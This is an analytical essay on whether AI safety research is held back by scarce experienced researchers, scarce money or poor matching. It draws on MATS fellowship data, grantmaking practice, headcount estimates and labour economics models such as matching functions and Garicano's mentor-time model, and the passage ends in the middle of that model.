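# What limits AI safety research: talent, funding or matching

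## How people and money enter AI safety research

AI safety research is work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether the systems pursue goals nobody intended or people misuse them. Some of it is technical, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour or working out what happens inside them. Some concerns governance, meaning the laws, standards and company rules that bind the people who build AI.

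Four kinds of employer hire these researchers. The AI companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams. Nonprofits do much of the remaining work. Redwood Research, for example, studies how to control models that may not be trustworthy, and METR measures what models can do. There are dozens of other nonprofits, most with ten staff or fewer. Universities have research groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and several governments have institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

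Companies pay for their own safety teams, and governments fund their own institutes and make some grants. Nonprofits and most training programmes depend on philanthropy, which comes from few sources. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of that philanthropic money, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), a survey of published writing about hiring in the field. Żurek had been in the field for four months and warns that a few people and organisations wrote most of the material surveyed. Other sources include employees of the AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation, and the individual donors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is also Coefficient's main donor.

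### From newcomer to researcher

People usually enter AI safety research through a fellowship, a fixed-term and typically funded programme in which an experienced researcher, called a mentor, supervises a newcomer's research. The running example here is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a nonprofit programme with 631 alumni and offices in Berkeley and London.

A physics graduate who decided early in 2026 to move into AI safety research would probably start with an introductory course, such as those run by the nonprofit BlueDot Impact, or with an AI safety group at her university. To join the winter 2027 MATS cohort, she then had to submit a general application by 6 September. It included her background, two longer written answers, a 20-minute reasoning test and the names of two referees. She also chose one or more of seven broad tracks, such as Empirical, Theory, or Policy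 and Governance. If she passed, she went through further evaluations in September, including a coding test of three to five hours for the Empirical track.

Once applicants to MATS advance in a track, they can apply to as many of its streams as they like. Each stream is a mentor or group of mentors with its own agenda and places. Mentors read the applications to their streams, often hold interviews or set work tests, and rank the people they would like to take. Applicants also rank streams, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to make offers in early to mid-November. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, the summer 2026 cohort was the first with a central initial screening; before that, each stream screened its own applicants.

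The choice of stream matters a good deal, because streams have little in common beyond the name. Some examples from MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme page:

- The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, wants people with a strong mathematical background. Each fellow sees a mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not unusual.
- Anthropic's mentors share one application. They pitch projects at the start, fellows spend about a week trying some out, and the project a fellow ends up with determines the main mentor.
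- One biosecurity mentor offers half an hour every Monday and Thursday, gives strategic direction only, and warns that he will not debug code.

Comparing these options is itself work for an outsider. Pranjal Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* describes applying as reading mentor pages, "project after project". By December 2026, Garg had spent some months applying, mostly without success.

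With its first autumn cohort, in 2026, MATS moved to three fellowships a year. The terms have changed from one cohort to the next:

| Cohort | Dates | Stipend | Compute budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2026 | 28 September to 4 December (10 weeks) | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| Winter 2027 | 19 January to 10 April (12 weeks) | $6,400 a month | up to $8,000 a month, or up to $16,000 for technical work |
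| Summer 2027 | 1 June to 20 August (12 weeks) | $19,200 in all | $24,000 in all |

The compute budget is money for running AI models in experiments. MATS also covers housing, meals and travel. MATS's *Summer 2026* page describes that summer's cohort as the largest so far. It had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so most mentors take one fellow or perhaps two. Three cohorts of that size a year would total about 360 fellows.

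In the first weeks our graduate settles on a project with her mentor. She normally submits a research plan halfway through and presents a poster at a symposium at the end. A research manager on the MATS staff also checks in with her most weeks and helps when the project stalls. She can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, at $7,680 a month under the current terms. MATS (2026) bases its decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan and the poster. About 80% of applicants get an extension, and about three quarters of all fellows continue, so about 60% of the time people spend at MATS falls in the extension. For most fellows, the advertised 12 weeks lead to something closer to a year of research. With an extension, our graduate would finish between the autumn of 2027 and the spring of 2028.

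Ideally, a fellowship leads to a job. MATS reports that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded an active AI safety startup. Some fellows do another fellowship instead. Christopher Clay looked through more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships and found that over 10% had done so.

AI companies run fellowships that also serve to recruit staff. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Each fellowship lasts four months and includes about $15,000 a month of compute, and over 35% of fellows in past cohorts joined the company's safety work full-time. OpenAI (2026) began a pilot fellowship in September, scheduled to run until February 2027. In AI governance, GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* gave people three months for a research project of their choice.

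Newer and much smaller programs also take people who already have a research career. The MATS Residency, which opened in August 2026, takes up to 30 experienced researchers a year for 6 to 24 months. Anthropic followed in November with placements of six weeks to six months for professors, founders and senior engineers from other fields, paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

All of these have short application windows. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), programmes run on annual or semi-annual cycles, and many winter cohorts had closed by October. Someone who misses a deadline may have to wait half a year or more for the same programme to reopen.

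### From proposal to grant

A new project needs a grantmaker, a person who finds, assesses and recommends projects for a funder. *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, is the fullest account of the work. 80,000 Hours has Coefficient Giving as its main funder, so its enthusiasm for the job deserves some skepticism, but there is little reason to doubt its description of the steps.

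Suppose two researchers want to leave an AI company and start a group that tests models. They might answer a request for proposals, a public notice of the kind of work a funder wants to support. A single notice can bring in 500 proposals. A grantmaker might also approach them after meeting them at a conference or reading their work. Sometimes the grantmaker thinks of the project first and then looks for someone to run it.

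The grantmaker then vets the application, which means judging whether the person or project is good enough to fund. The grantmaker asks whether the project would matter if it went well, and whether the applicants are likely to make it go well. Grantmakers in AI safety rely mostly on rules of thumb, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They use rough calculations for narrower questions, such as the chance that a bill gets through Congress. Because applicants present their case in the best light, the grantmaker also talks to their former colleagues and to experts with no stake in the outcome.

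If the grantmaker still leans towards funding the group, the two sides agree on terms. The funder may pay for all or part of the plan, and may promise more money if the group reaches certain milestones. The grantmaker writes up the case for a senior colleague, or at some funders for the donor, who gives final approval. Afterwards the two sides are in touch anywhere from once a year to every other week.

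Fast grant decisions matter because founders have alternatives. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major AI company and launched an organisation with Coefficient's seed money. Both had other offers, and she thinks that if Coefficient had decided more slowly, it would probably not have made the grant and the organisation would not exist.

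In 2019, MATS was a side project of some students around a Stanford group on existential risk, and Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it had no permanent full-time staff. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to give over $1 billion in 2026.

### How many people there are

Nobody has a reliable count of the people in the field. Żurek listed a 2026 headcount among the things someone should publish, and the last estimate she considered good dates from 2023.

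The number in circulation is about 1,400 full-time workers, and it is an extrapolation. Under it lies a count from September 2025 of organisations known for AI safety work, with staff numbers estimated largely from their websites. That count came to about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, or 1,100 together, against some 400 in 2022. This is growth of roughly 40% a year, and a further eight months or so at that pace gives 1,400. (Carried on to December 2026, the same sum gives nearly 1,700.)

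The count has errors in both directions. It includes 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant, and it counts one nonprofit, Apart Research, twice. But it lists only 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where one of the center's researchers put the number at 18. It also leaves out academics who do safety work without the label and seems to have missed some Chinese institutes. A grantmaker at Coefficient who disputed the 1,400 figure expected the true number to be higher, mainly because of missing academics and company staff.

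Two rough checks support the grantmaker's view. The count lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, but if about a third of Anthropic's fellows joined its safety work, they alone would by now number roughly 50 to 70. MATS had supported over 500 people by January 2026. If three quarters of them work in the field, that is around 375 people, or a third of the entire 2025 count, from a single programme. That is possible, but it is more plausible if the field is larger than the count. So 1,400 is probably a low estimate of the people at organisations that carry the AI safety label, though it is unclear how low.

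LinkedIn reported in autumn 2026 that vacancies connected with AI safety had risen 91% in twelve months, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026). This newer figure does not settle the question, because it counts vacancies rather than people and the category is broad enough to include policy jobs on child safety.

Żurek forecast in May that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish fellowships in 2026, but didn't set out a method, so the figure is hard to check. It probably counts completed fellowships, in which case anyone who does two in a year appears twice. Even with a generous allowance for that, more people would finish fellowships in a year than the 1,400 that the standard estimate gives for the whole field. Either the field is a good deal larger than 1,400 or many of this year's fellows will not find work in it, and both may well be true.

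The number of grantmakers is smaller and no more certain. Żurek repeats an estimate of 30 to 60 worldwide by Julian Hazell, formerly a grantmaker at Coefficient and now at the Astralis Foundation. Hazell made the estimate in about twenty minutes in March 2026 and had low confidence in it. It counts only people who investigate and recommend grants themselves; he would say 70 to 90 if programme leaders and advisers were included. He is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten, because the group is small and he knows the people in it. But the number changes quickly. The funder Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient's technical team tripled over the same time.

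Applicants, employers and funders give accounts that are hard to reconcile. Fellowships reject nearly everyone who applies. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and the large number of rejections prompted *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026). Yet employers say they cannot find the people they need, and some fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Funders say they have more money than their staff can place well, but when Coefficient advertised for more grantmakers in spring 2026, too few people applied, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, and it had to extend the deadline to 24 May. A simple shortage of willing people or money does not explain both the rejections and the funders' difficulty spending what they have.

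## What it means for a field to be constrained

*Constraints on effective altruism* gives the example of two nonprofits that have ten staff each and would like to grow. Organisation A has $5 million a year and has spent a year trying to hire, but has found nobody suitable. Organisation B has had offers from several suitable people but can't afford them, because its budget of under $1 million a year only just covers its costs. The article is on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that has supplied much of AI safety's money and many of its staff. In the article's terms, A is more talent constrained, because access to skilled people is the main thing limiting its work, and B is more funding constrained. Most organisations lie somewhere between the two.

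A field that contains both A and B is harder to classify. If some of B's applicants would suit A, the two organisations have enough money and people between them, and lack only a way to find this out. But if A needs someone who has led research before, and B's applicants have just finished their first fellowship, the field is short of people with experience leading research.

80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018) argues that fields usually lack specific skills rather than talent in general, and that the more specific the skill, the less likely it is that any given talented person can help. An organisation can also be short of both money and people, or of neither. Several organisations that 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2018 reported being short of neither, possibly because they had nobody free to manage new staff. Wildeford's *Eight Fundamental Constraints for Growing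 a Research Organization* (2024) lists eight things that can stop a research organisation from growing, and adds that the one that matters may change over time.

Some people object to saying that a whole field is constrained by anything. On a production line, the slowest machine sets the pace, and speeding up any other machine achieves nothing. In AI safety, by contrast, adding either money or people leads to more research. Funders also choose how to divide their money between training newcomers and paying for research. If one clearly gave better returns, they would presumably shift money towards it until the advantage disappeared. On this argument, the returns should be about equal, and it makes little sense to single out one input as the constraint.

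The point about hard limits is correct. The conclusion doesn't follow, though, and a small model helps to see why.

### Money, mentors and juniors

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a research project takes one junior researcher, a quarter of a mentor's time, and $250,000 a year for pay and computing. The field has $50 million a year, 40 mentors and 300 juniors. The money would cover 200 projects and the juniors could staff 300, but the mentors can supervise only 160. If nobody can change the proportions, the field runs 160 projects, the smallest of the three numbers.

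A 41st mentor would add four projects, but another million dollars or another junior would add none. Meanwhile, $10 million goes unspent and 140 juniors have no place, however good they are. A shortage of mentors alone can therefore cause both unspent money and many rejections of newcomers.

With 50 mentors, the field reaches 200 projects and the money runs out, so money becomes the limit and 100 juniors still have no place. 80,000 Hours describes the opposite change starting in 2014, when large funders, especially Open Philanthropy, entered several of the areas it cares about. Demand for certain skills rose faster than the number of people who had them, and the bottleneck moved from money to people.

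In practice the proportions can bend. A mentor can take six juniors instead of four and give each less time, or a junior with a bigger computing budget can get further alone. A common way to model this is to multiply the inputs together:

output = k × money^0.3 × mentors^0.4 × juniors^0.3

The exponents give the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%, so 1% more mentors means about 0.4% more output. The constant k just sets the scale, and here it makes the same field produce 160 projects again. Now every input adds something, as the objection holds. What matters to a funder is how much it adds for the price:

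| Extra input | Projects added | Assumed cost of getting it | Projects per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One junior | 0.16 | $50,000 to recruit and train | 3.1 |
| One mentor | 1.6 | $1 million to attract or train | 1.6 |
| $1 million in running costs | 0.95 | $1 million | 0.95 |

One mentor adds as many projects as ten juniors, but at these prices the funder gets more projects per dollar by hiring juniors. If a mentor cost $400,000, a million dollars would pay for two and a half mentors and add 3.9 projects, more than the same money would add if spent on juniors. Mentors and juniors add the same number of projects per dollar when a mentor costs roughly $500,000.

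The binding constraint is the input on which an extra dollar would increase output most, given the supply of the other inputs. Two people who agree on how useful mentors are can still disagree about whether mentors are the binding constraint, because they disagree about how much it costs to get one.

80,000 Hours has sometimes used a different definition, under which an organisation is talent constrained if a suitable person would typically do more for it by taking the job than by earning money elsewhere and donating it. Whether an organisation counts as constrained then depends on what that person could earn elsewhere. An organisation looking for a chief operating officer would seem less constrained than one looking for a community organiser, because good operations people can earn high salaries. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this problem in a footnote.

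Development economists use "binding constraint" in much the same sense as here. In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani apply it to the distortion whose removal would raise a country's growth most, and they stress that whether an input is the binding constraint always depends on the other inputs. They compare several countries that expanded schooling after 1970. Ghana came fairly close to Mexico's level of schooling by 2005, yet its income per person stagnated. Thailand's schooling improved the least of the group, but its economy boomed. The comparison is too crude to show what held Ghana back, but it does show that a large increase in a plausible input can achieve little. Santos and Hani also distinguish countries with too few skilled people from those where firms can't get access to the skilled people who exist, which is close to the distinction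 at issue in AI safety.

Funders may not have already evened out the returns on the three inputs, because they can only do so for things they can buy fairly quickly. An experienced researcher takes years to train, and a few dozen grantmakers may not notice that one kind of spending has become a better buy than another. Returns could easily stay far apart for several years, which is a long time in AI. If all three inputs were equally good buys, it would not be worth arguing over which one binds. In the example, that would happen if a mentor cost about $1.7 million and a junior about $170,000.

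A related worry is that talent and funding constraints are the same thing. *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, a blog post about hiring between 2018 and 2020, opens with a critic's comment that a shortage exists only at a given price. The critic's example is that nobody would say there are no onions, only that there are none at 10 rupees a kilo. An organisation that can't find a researcher at the salary it offers, and can't afford to offer more, may really be short of money.

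A shortage of talent is sometimes also a shortage of money. If Organisation A could hire a good researcher by offering a salary it can't afford, it is short of money too. But in the version of the model with fixed proportions, the field already has $10 million it can't use. More project grants would do nothing, while spending the same money on attracting mentors would help. The two constraints are distinct as long as the effect of extra money depends on how it is spent.

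Hiring an extra researcher can cost well over that person's salary. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that has to offer 10% more to attract an eleventh, and gives everyone the same raise out of fairness. If the old salary was $150,000, the ten raises cost $150,000 in total and the new person costs $165,000, so the eleventh hire adds $315,000 to the payroll. Many of the people an organisation wants don't care very much about pay, so even a large raise may attract few of them.

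### Why vacancies and job seekers coexist

In the model above, any mentor with a free place finds a suitable junior at once. People who think the field's main problem is matching would reject that assumption. Economists have a well-developed theory of what happens when it doesn't hold, and Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides received the 2010 Nobel prize in economics for that theory. *Markets with Search Frictions* (2010), published by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, sets out the main ideas.

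Real labour markets always have both vacancies and job seekers, unlike a simple textbook market, where pay adjusts until the number of jobs equals the number of people who want them. Employers and workers need time and money to find each other, and they meet in pairs rather than all at once, so at any moment some people on each side are still looking. Employers open vacancies as long as the expected gain from filling one covers the cost of keeping it open, so they open fewer when vacancies become slow to fill.

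Economists usually summarise the whole process in a matching function, a formula for the number of hires in a period:

M = A·U^a·V^(1−a)

Here M is the number of hires, U the number of job seekers and V the number of vacancies. A is how well the market matches people, which depends on everything from job boards to the speed of interviews. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the percentage by which hires rise when the number of job seekers rises by 1%. Market tightness is V/U, the number of vacancies per job seeker.

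Suppose a field has 400 job seekers and 100 vacancies, with a = 0.5 and a monthly A of 0.2. Then M = 0.2 × √(400 × 100) = 40 hires that month. Each job seeker has a 10% chance of finding a job that month, and the average vacancy stays open for 100/40 = 2.5 months.

If an outreach campaign then doubles the number of job seekers to 800, hires rise by 41%, to about 57. Each person's chance of being hired falls by 29%, to about 7%, and the average vacancy fills in 1.8 months instead of 2.5. The campaign helps employers and the field but makes each applicant less likely to be hired. If the number of vacancies also doubles, to 200, hires reach 80 and each applicant's chance returns to 10%. Doubling A with the original 400 job seekers and 100 vacancies would also give 80 hires.

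A value of 0.5 for a is reasonable but not certain. Petrongolo and Pissarides (2001), in *Looking into the Black Box*, reviewed estimates from many countries and put the plausible range at 0.5 to 0.7. At 0.7, doubling the number of job seekers raises hires by 62% and cuts each person's chance of being hired by 19%. These estimates come mostly from whole countries and large industries, and the value might be quite different in a field with a few thousand people.

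If 40 people a month leave their jobs and start looking for new ones, the field needs 40 hires a month to keep employment steady. It can get them with 400 job seekers and 100 vacancies, with 200 of each, or with 100 job seekers and 400 vacancies. Plotting these combinations gives a downward-sloping line called the Beveridge curve. When employers have more money to hire, the field moves along the curve towards more vacancies and fewer job seekers. When matching gets worse, the whole curve moves outward. If A fell from 0.2 to 0.1, for example, the field would need 400 job seekers and 400 vacancies, instead of 200 of each, to produce the same 40 hires.

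Comparing the numbers of job seekers and vacancies may help tell the three views apart. Many job seekers and few vacancies would point to a shortage of money, many vacancies and few suitable job seekers to a shortage of people, and many of both to poor matching. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, US data on unemployment and vacancies mostly moved along one curve from 2000 until the financial crisis, when the curve shifted markedly outward, meaning there were more vacancies at the same level of unemployment.

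The test is hard to use in AI safety for two reasons. First, the field is growing fast, and a field twice the size will have more vacancies and more job seekers even if matching is no worse. Economists usually correct for this by dividing both by the size of the labour force, but nobody knows the size of this one. The 91% rise in vacancies that LinkedIn reported in 2026 therefore means little on its own. Second, a field where people change jobs more often also has more vacancies and job seekers.

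### Coordination failures and congestion

Matching can fail even if everybody is suitable and every employer has money. Suppose 100 people each apply to one of 100 jobs at random, without knowing where the others are applying, and each employer hires one of its applicants. The chance that a given job gets no application is (1 − 1/100)^100, or about 37%. So about 63 jobs are filled, leaving 37 jobs empty and 37 people without work.

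Sending more applications helps at first. If each person applies to three jobs at random and each employer makes one offer, about 68% of people end up with a job. With more applications than that, the share falls because more employers make offers to the same person. When everybody applies everywhere and employers differ in whom they like best, the share is back to 63%. Real employers turn to their second choice, so the real loss is smaller, but each round takes weeks and the second choice may have taken another job by then. A clearinghouse that collects ranked lists from both sides can avoid most of these duplicate offers.

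In *The Matching Function*, Angelis and Bramoullé (2026) extend this kind of model to cases where people search with different intensity. They find that, for a given average number of applications per person, inequality in how many each person sends always reduces matches. A rise in the average can also reduce matches if inequality rises too. In AI safety, a minority of applicants who apply to every fellowship could therefore reduce matches even as total applications rise.

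However, suitability makes more difference than the number of applications. Petrongolo and Pissarides describe a version in which only some applicants could do a given job. Suppose a fellowship gets 33 applications for each place, spread at random over its mentors, and each applicant has a 3% chance of suiting their mentor. The average place then gets one suitable applicant, but about 37% of places get none. The fellowship turns away 98% of its applicants and still can't fill those places. A very low acceptance rate is therefore compatible with a shortage of suitable people. 80,000 Hours made the same point more informally, arguing that if a typical employer takes 1–10% of applicants, one that is three times as keen to hire will still take only 3–30%.

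Random applications are also a doubtful assumption in a small field with public job boards. Petrongolo and Pissarides discuss an alternative model, by Melvyn Coles and Eric Smith, in which job seekers know about every vacancy. The people and jobs left over after one round don't suit each other, so they can only match with new arrivals. This may be closer to how experienced applicants search in AI safety. If so, a job seeker and a vacancy could both go unmatched for months, even with full information, until a suitable new job or applicant appears.

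Each person who joins a job search lowers the other applicants' chances, an effect called the congestion externality. An applicant who searches harder also gains partly at the others' expense, and has no reason to take this into account. But searching harder also helps employers, whose vacancies fill sooner. Whether people search too much or too little depends on which effect is larger. Using a model where both sides choose how hard to look, Pissarides found in 1984 that they generally look too little. Congestion alone therefore doesn't show that people are sending too many applications. For a fellowship that already gets dozens of applications per place, though, one more probably adds little.

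The two effects balance when the job seekers' share of the gain from a match equals a, the exponent on job seekers in the matching function. This is the Hosios condition, named after the economist Arthur Hosios, and when it holds, the market does as well as its frictions allow. Roughly, each side's share of the gain should reflect how much it contributes to making matches happen. With a = 0.5, the two sides should split the gain evenly. Employers then open too few vacancies if job seekers get more than half, and too many if they get less.

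Ordinary wage bargaining does not ensure that a field has the right number of places and applications. There is even less reason to expect this in AI safety, because fellowships set one stipend for everyone and most of the value of the research goes to people outside the bargain. It would be surprising if the field had the right numbers by chance.

Congestion also affects some applicants more than others. If employers always prefer experienced applicants, newcomers get only the jobs that no experienced person applied for. Doubling the number of newcomers would then make it much harder for newcomers to find jobs, without changing an experienced researcher's chances. A single figure for vacancies per job seeker wouldn't show this difference, so it makes sense to count junior and senior posts separately.

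### Mismatch or a general shortage of jobs

Better matching can't do much if there aren't enough jobs. In *Do Matching Frictions Explain Unemployment*, Michaillat (2012) modelled a labour market in which there can be too few jobs even with perfect matching. He found that in a recession, the lack of jobs drives unemployment up and matching frictions contribute little, because employers can recruit easily and cheaply. Similarly, if AI safety organisations can hire good people quickly and cheaply, poor matching isn't limiting them.

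*Mismatch Unemployment* (Şahin, Song and colleagues, 2013) measures how much of a shortfall in hiring comes from people looking for work in the wrong places. It divides the labour market into sectors, each with its own vacancies and job seekers, and compares actual hiring with what a hypothetical planner could achieve. The planner can move job seekers between sectors for free but can't speed up matching within a sector. In the simplest case, where sectors differ only in their numbers of vacancies, the planner moves people until every sector has the same number of vacancies per job seeker. The mismatch index is the share of the planner's hires that the actual market fails to make.

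Suppose that in the earlier field, with 400 job seekers and 100 vacancies, 80 of the vacancies are in technical research and 20 in governance, but the job seekers split evenly between the two. The sectors make about 25 and 13 hires, or 38 in all. The planner would put 320 people in technical research and 80 in governance, and get 40 hires. So the index is about 5%, which is perhaps less than the imbalance suggests. Large losses require a more extreme mismatch. If 90% of vacancies were technical and 90% of job seekers were looking in governance, the index would be 40%.

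Halving the vacancies in both sectors leaves the index unchanged, so the method can separate mismatch from a general shortage of jobs. US unemployment rose by 5.4 percentage points between 2006 and October 2009. By this method, mismatch between industries accounted for 0.75 points of that rise, and mismatch between narrower occupations accounted for 1.6 points. Even the higher figure is less than a third of the rise. Mismatch between places played no apparent role.

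These figures are upper bounds in one respect, because they treat retraining and moving house as free. But the index misses any mismatch inside a category, so it rises as the categories get finer. Şahin and colleagues give the example of a county with many vacancies for web developers and many unemployed web developers. The index would show little mismatch there, even if the unemployed developers' skills were out of date.

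The choice of categories could change the index for AI safety a lot. It would probably be low with only two categories, technical research and governance, but could be much higher if each MATS stream were its own category. Calculating the index requires the number of vacancies and job seekers in each category, plus data on hires to estimate the exponent a. Vacancies are fairly easy to count, but job seekers are harder to count by category, partly because the same person often applies in several.

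### What each view predicts

The table sets out what one would expect to see if each view were right about the binding constraint.

| | Experienced researchers are scarce | Money is scarce | Matching is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancy duration | Long for senior posts, short for junior ones | Short, and few vacancies | Long even where suitable people apply |
| Pay | Rises for experienced people | Flat or low, with people willing to accept less | No clear prediction |
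| Quality of rejected applicants | Senior applicants below the required standard, but many good juniors | As good as the people who got in, at all levels | Often good, and some better than the people who got in |
| Unspent money | Yes, with few good projects left to fund | No, and good projects go without | Yes, while good projects go without |
| Effect of a funding increase | Higher pay and more poaching, with little extra research at first | More hires of similar quality, fairly quickly | More applications and longer queues, unless the money pays for vetting |

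Some of these predictions overlap more than people in the debate tend to acknowledge. Good junior researchers get rejected on all three views, so their rejection is weak evidence for any of them. The rejection of a good senior researcher would be evidence against the view that talent is scarce. Unspent money is evidence against the view that funding is scarce, but it doesn't help to choose between the other two. That requires knowing whether good projects are going unfunded.

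Pay is the easiest of the five indicators to observe in AI safety, because many organisations advertise it. But AI companies compete for the same people to build more capable models, so high pay for experienced researchers may reflect that competition rather than anything about safety research. Vacancy duration is partly visible, since anyone can record when an advert appears and disappears. But some organisations leave a general advert up all year, and others hire people they already know without advertising.

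Outsiders can only partly observe unspent money. Large funders announce budgets and sometimes complain that they can't spend them well. But a foundation may also hold money back because it expects better opportunities later, which looks the same from outside as a lack of good projects today. Good projects without funding are even harder to observe, since many never start.

Programmes mostly don't know how good their rejected applicants were, because an application score is only an estimate of how well someone would have done. To find out, a programme would have to follow the people it rejected for several years, or admit some borderline applicants at random and compare them with the others.

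The effect of more funding should be the most informative, and Coefficient Giving's large increase for 2026 is a chance to observe it. But fellowships expanded, AI companies hired more safety staff, and public interest grew at the same time, so any change in hiring or pay could come from those instead. Comparing research areas that received much more money with similar areas that didn't would be better evidence than looking at the field as a whole.

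## The view that experienced researchers are scarce

The idea that AI safety lacks people more than money goes back at least to 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). At the time, many effective altruists thought about doing good mainly in terms of donations. 80,000 Hours proposed asking whether a paid worker with a particular skill would do much more for a cause than a donation equal to their salary.

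80,000 Hours thought AI safety was short of talented researchers more than money. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had recently raised large grants but might not find enough talented researchers to hire. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it estimated was enough to fund the remaining good proposals. 80,000 Hours also knew of billionaires who wanted to pay for safety researchers but didn't think there were enough good ones.

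80,000 Hours expected the shortage to get worse, because Open Philanthropy was about to spend far more and no similar increase in researchers was coming. Open Philanthropy did spend far more, but newcomers also arrived, and 80,000 Hours had by 2018 seen some posts go from hard to fill to having so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell the top ones apart. People who hold the view today usually make a narrower claim, that the field has plenty of promising juniors but too few researchers who can supervise them.

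### What employers told MATS

The most detailed recent evidence comes from interviews John Teichman conducted for MATS in the last quarter of 2025. He spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, government bodies and foundations. His main finding was that technical organisations can't take on many of the talented juniors entering the field because they have too few senior people to supervise them. Even with money to hire, a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality drops.

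This makes employers extremely selective. Nobody is free to train a new colleague, so they look for people who can set their own research agenda and contribute right away. The skill they find hardest to develop in others is knowing, without constant guidance, which directions are promising, how large a project should be and what to do next, which the field calls research taste. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers similarly said their main difficulty was finding people who can lead work independently and care deeply about AI risk.

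Employers with little time to supervise also need to avoid hiring mistakes. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague they know who has done so, over credentials, interviews and even publications. They give little weight to academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Fellowships help because a mentor sees the fellow work for months and can then vouch for them. But some interviewees thought even three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

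Some organisations were limited by something other than supervision. Internal headcount rules stopped some larger ones from hiring, even though they had room for more people. AI companies mostly use their own engineers to build safety research into their products, which takes years of software experience and knowledge of the company's systems. In governance, the main shortage was of people with both direct experience of government and knowledge of policy.

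Teichman's report summarises impressions, so it doesn't show how many of the 23 interviewees mentioned supervision or how strongly they felt about it. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and few of the interviews concerned governance. MATS also has an interest in the subject, though a programme that trains juniors doesn't obviously benefit from finding that employers can't absorb them. A more serious problem is that employers who trust only people their colleagues can vouch for will find few acceptable seniors, however many exist.

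MATS had done a similar exercise in the winter and spring of 2024, when yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews. They sorted researchers into three types. Connectors come up with new research agendas, Iterators run experiments quickly within existing ones, and Amplifiers mainly manage people and projects. AI companies and small organisations most wanted Iterators, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers. Few wanted Connectors, though one reader objected that asking existing organisations about this is a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants.

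The 2024 project began as a check on the common claim that research leadership is the field's main bottleneck. In it, yams and colleagues found the claim somewhat accurate, mostly for mid-sized organisations, though even there people skills often mattered more than research insight. Organisations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of money. Funders of independent researchers thought there were plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more of them to work on established agendas.

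In 2024 employers mostly wanted more people to run experiments, and by late 2025 they mostly wanted people to supervise such people. We would expect this if fellowships had produced many Iterators but few managers in the meantime. But the comparison is loose, because the second round covered more governance work and MATS didn't formally check how well the first report had held up. Most of the technical organisations interviewed in 2025 also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work.

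Job adverts also support this view. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers the 69 vacancies that eight AI safety organisations had open on 17 June 2026. About 46% had explicitly senior titles, and only 6%, or roughly four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. Only 11 adverts gave a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four.

However, a count on a single day gives extra weight to vacancies that stay open longer. If an organisation advertised one senior and one junior post every month, and senior posts took six months to fill while junior ones took one, the count would show six senior vacancies for every junior one. Senior people would still be hard to find in that case, but the same count could also result from organisations creating more senior jobs. Some of the senior titles, such as Chief of Staff, also have little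 to do with supervising research.

### How a mentor's time limits a team

A 2000 model by the economist Luis Garicano helps explain why a few missing experts can hold back many other people. In the model, workers face problems of varying difficulty. Learning to solve each kind of problem takes effort, so it would be wasteful for everyone to learn the rare ones. Most workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to an expert. Answering each question takes the expert time, which limits how many workers one expert can support.

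For a mentor with several juniors, the limit is:

juniors per mentor = T / (q × h × (1 − s))

Here T is the number of hours a week the mentor has for supervision, q is the number of problems each junior meets in a week, and h is the number of hours the mentor spends on each question. The share of problems that a junior can solve alone is s. Suppose the mentor has 16 hours, each junior meets ten problems, and each question takes an hour:

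| Share of problems the junior solves alone | Mentor's hours per junior | Juniors per mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 2 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 |
| 80% | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1 | 16 |

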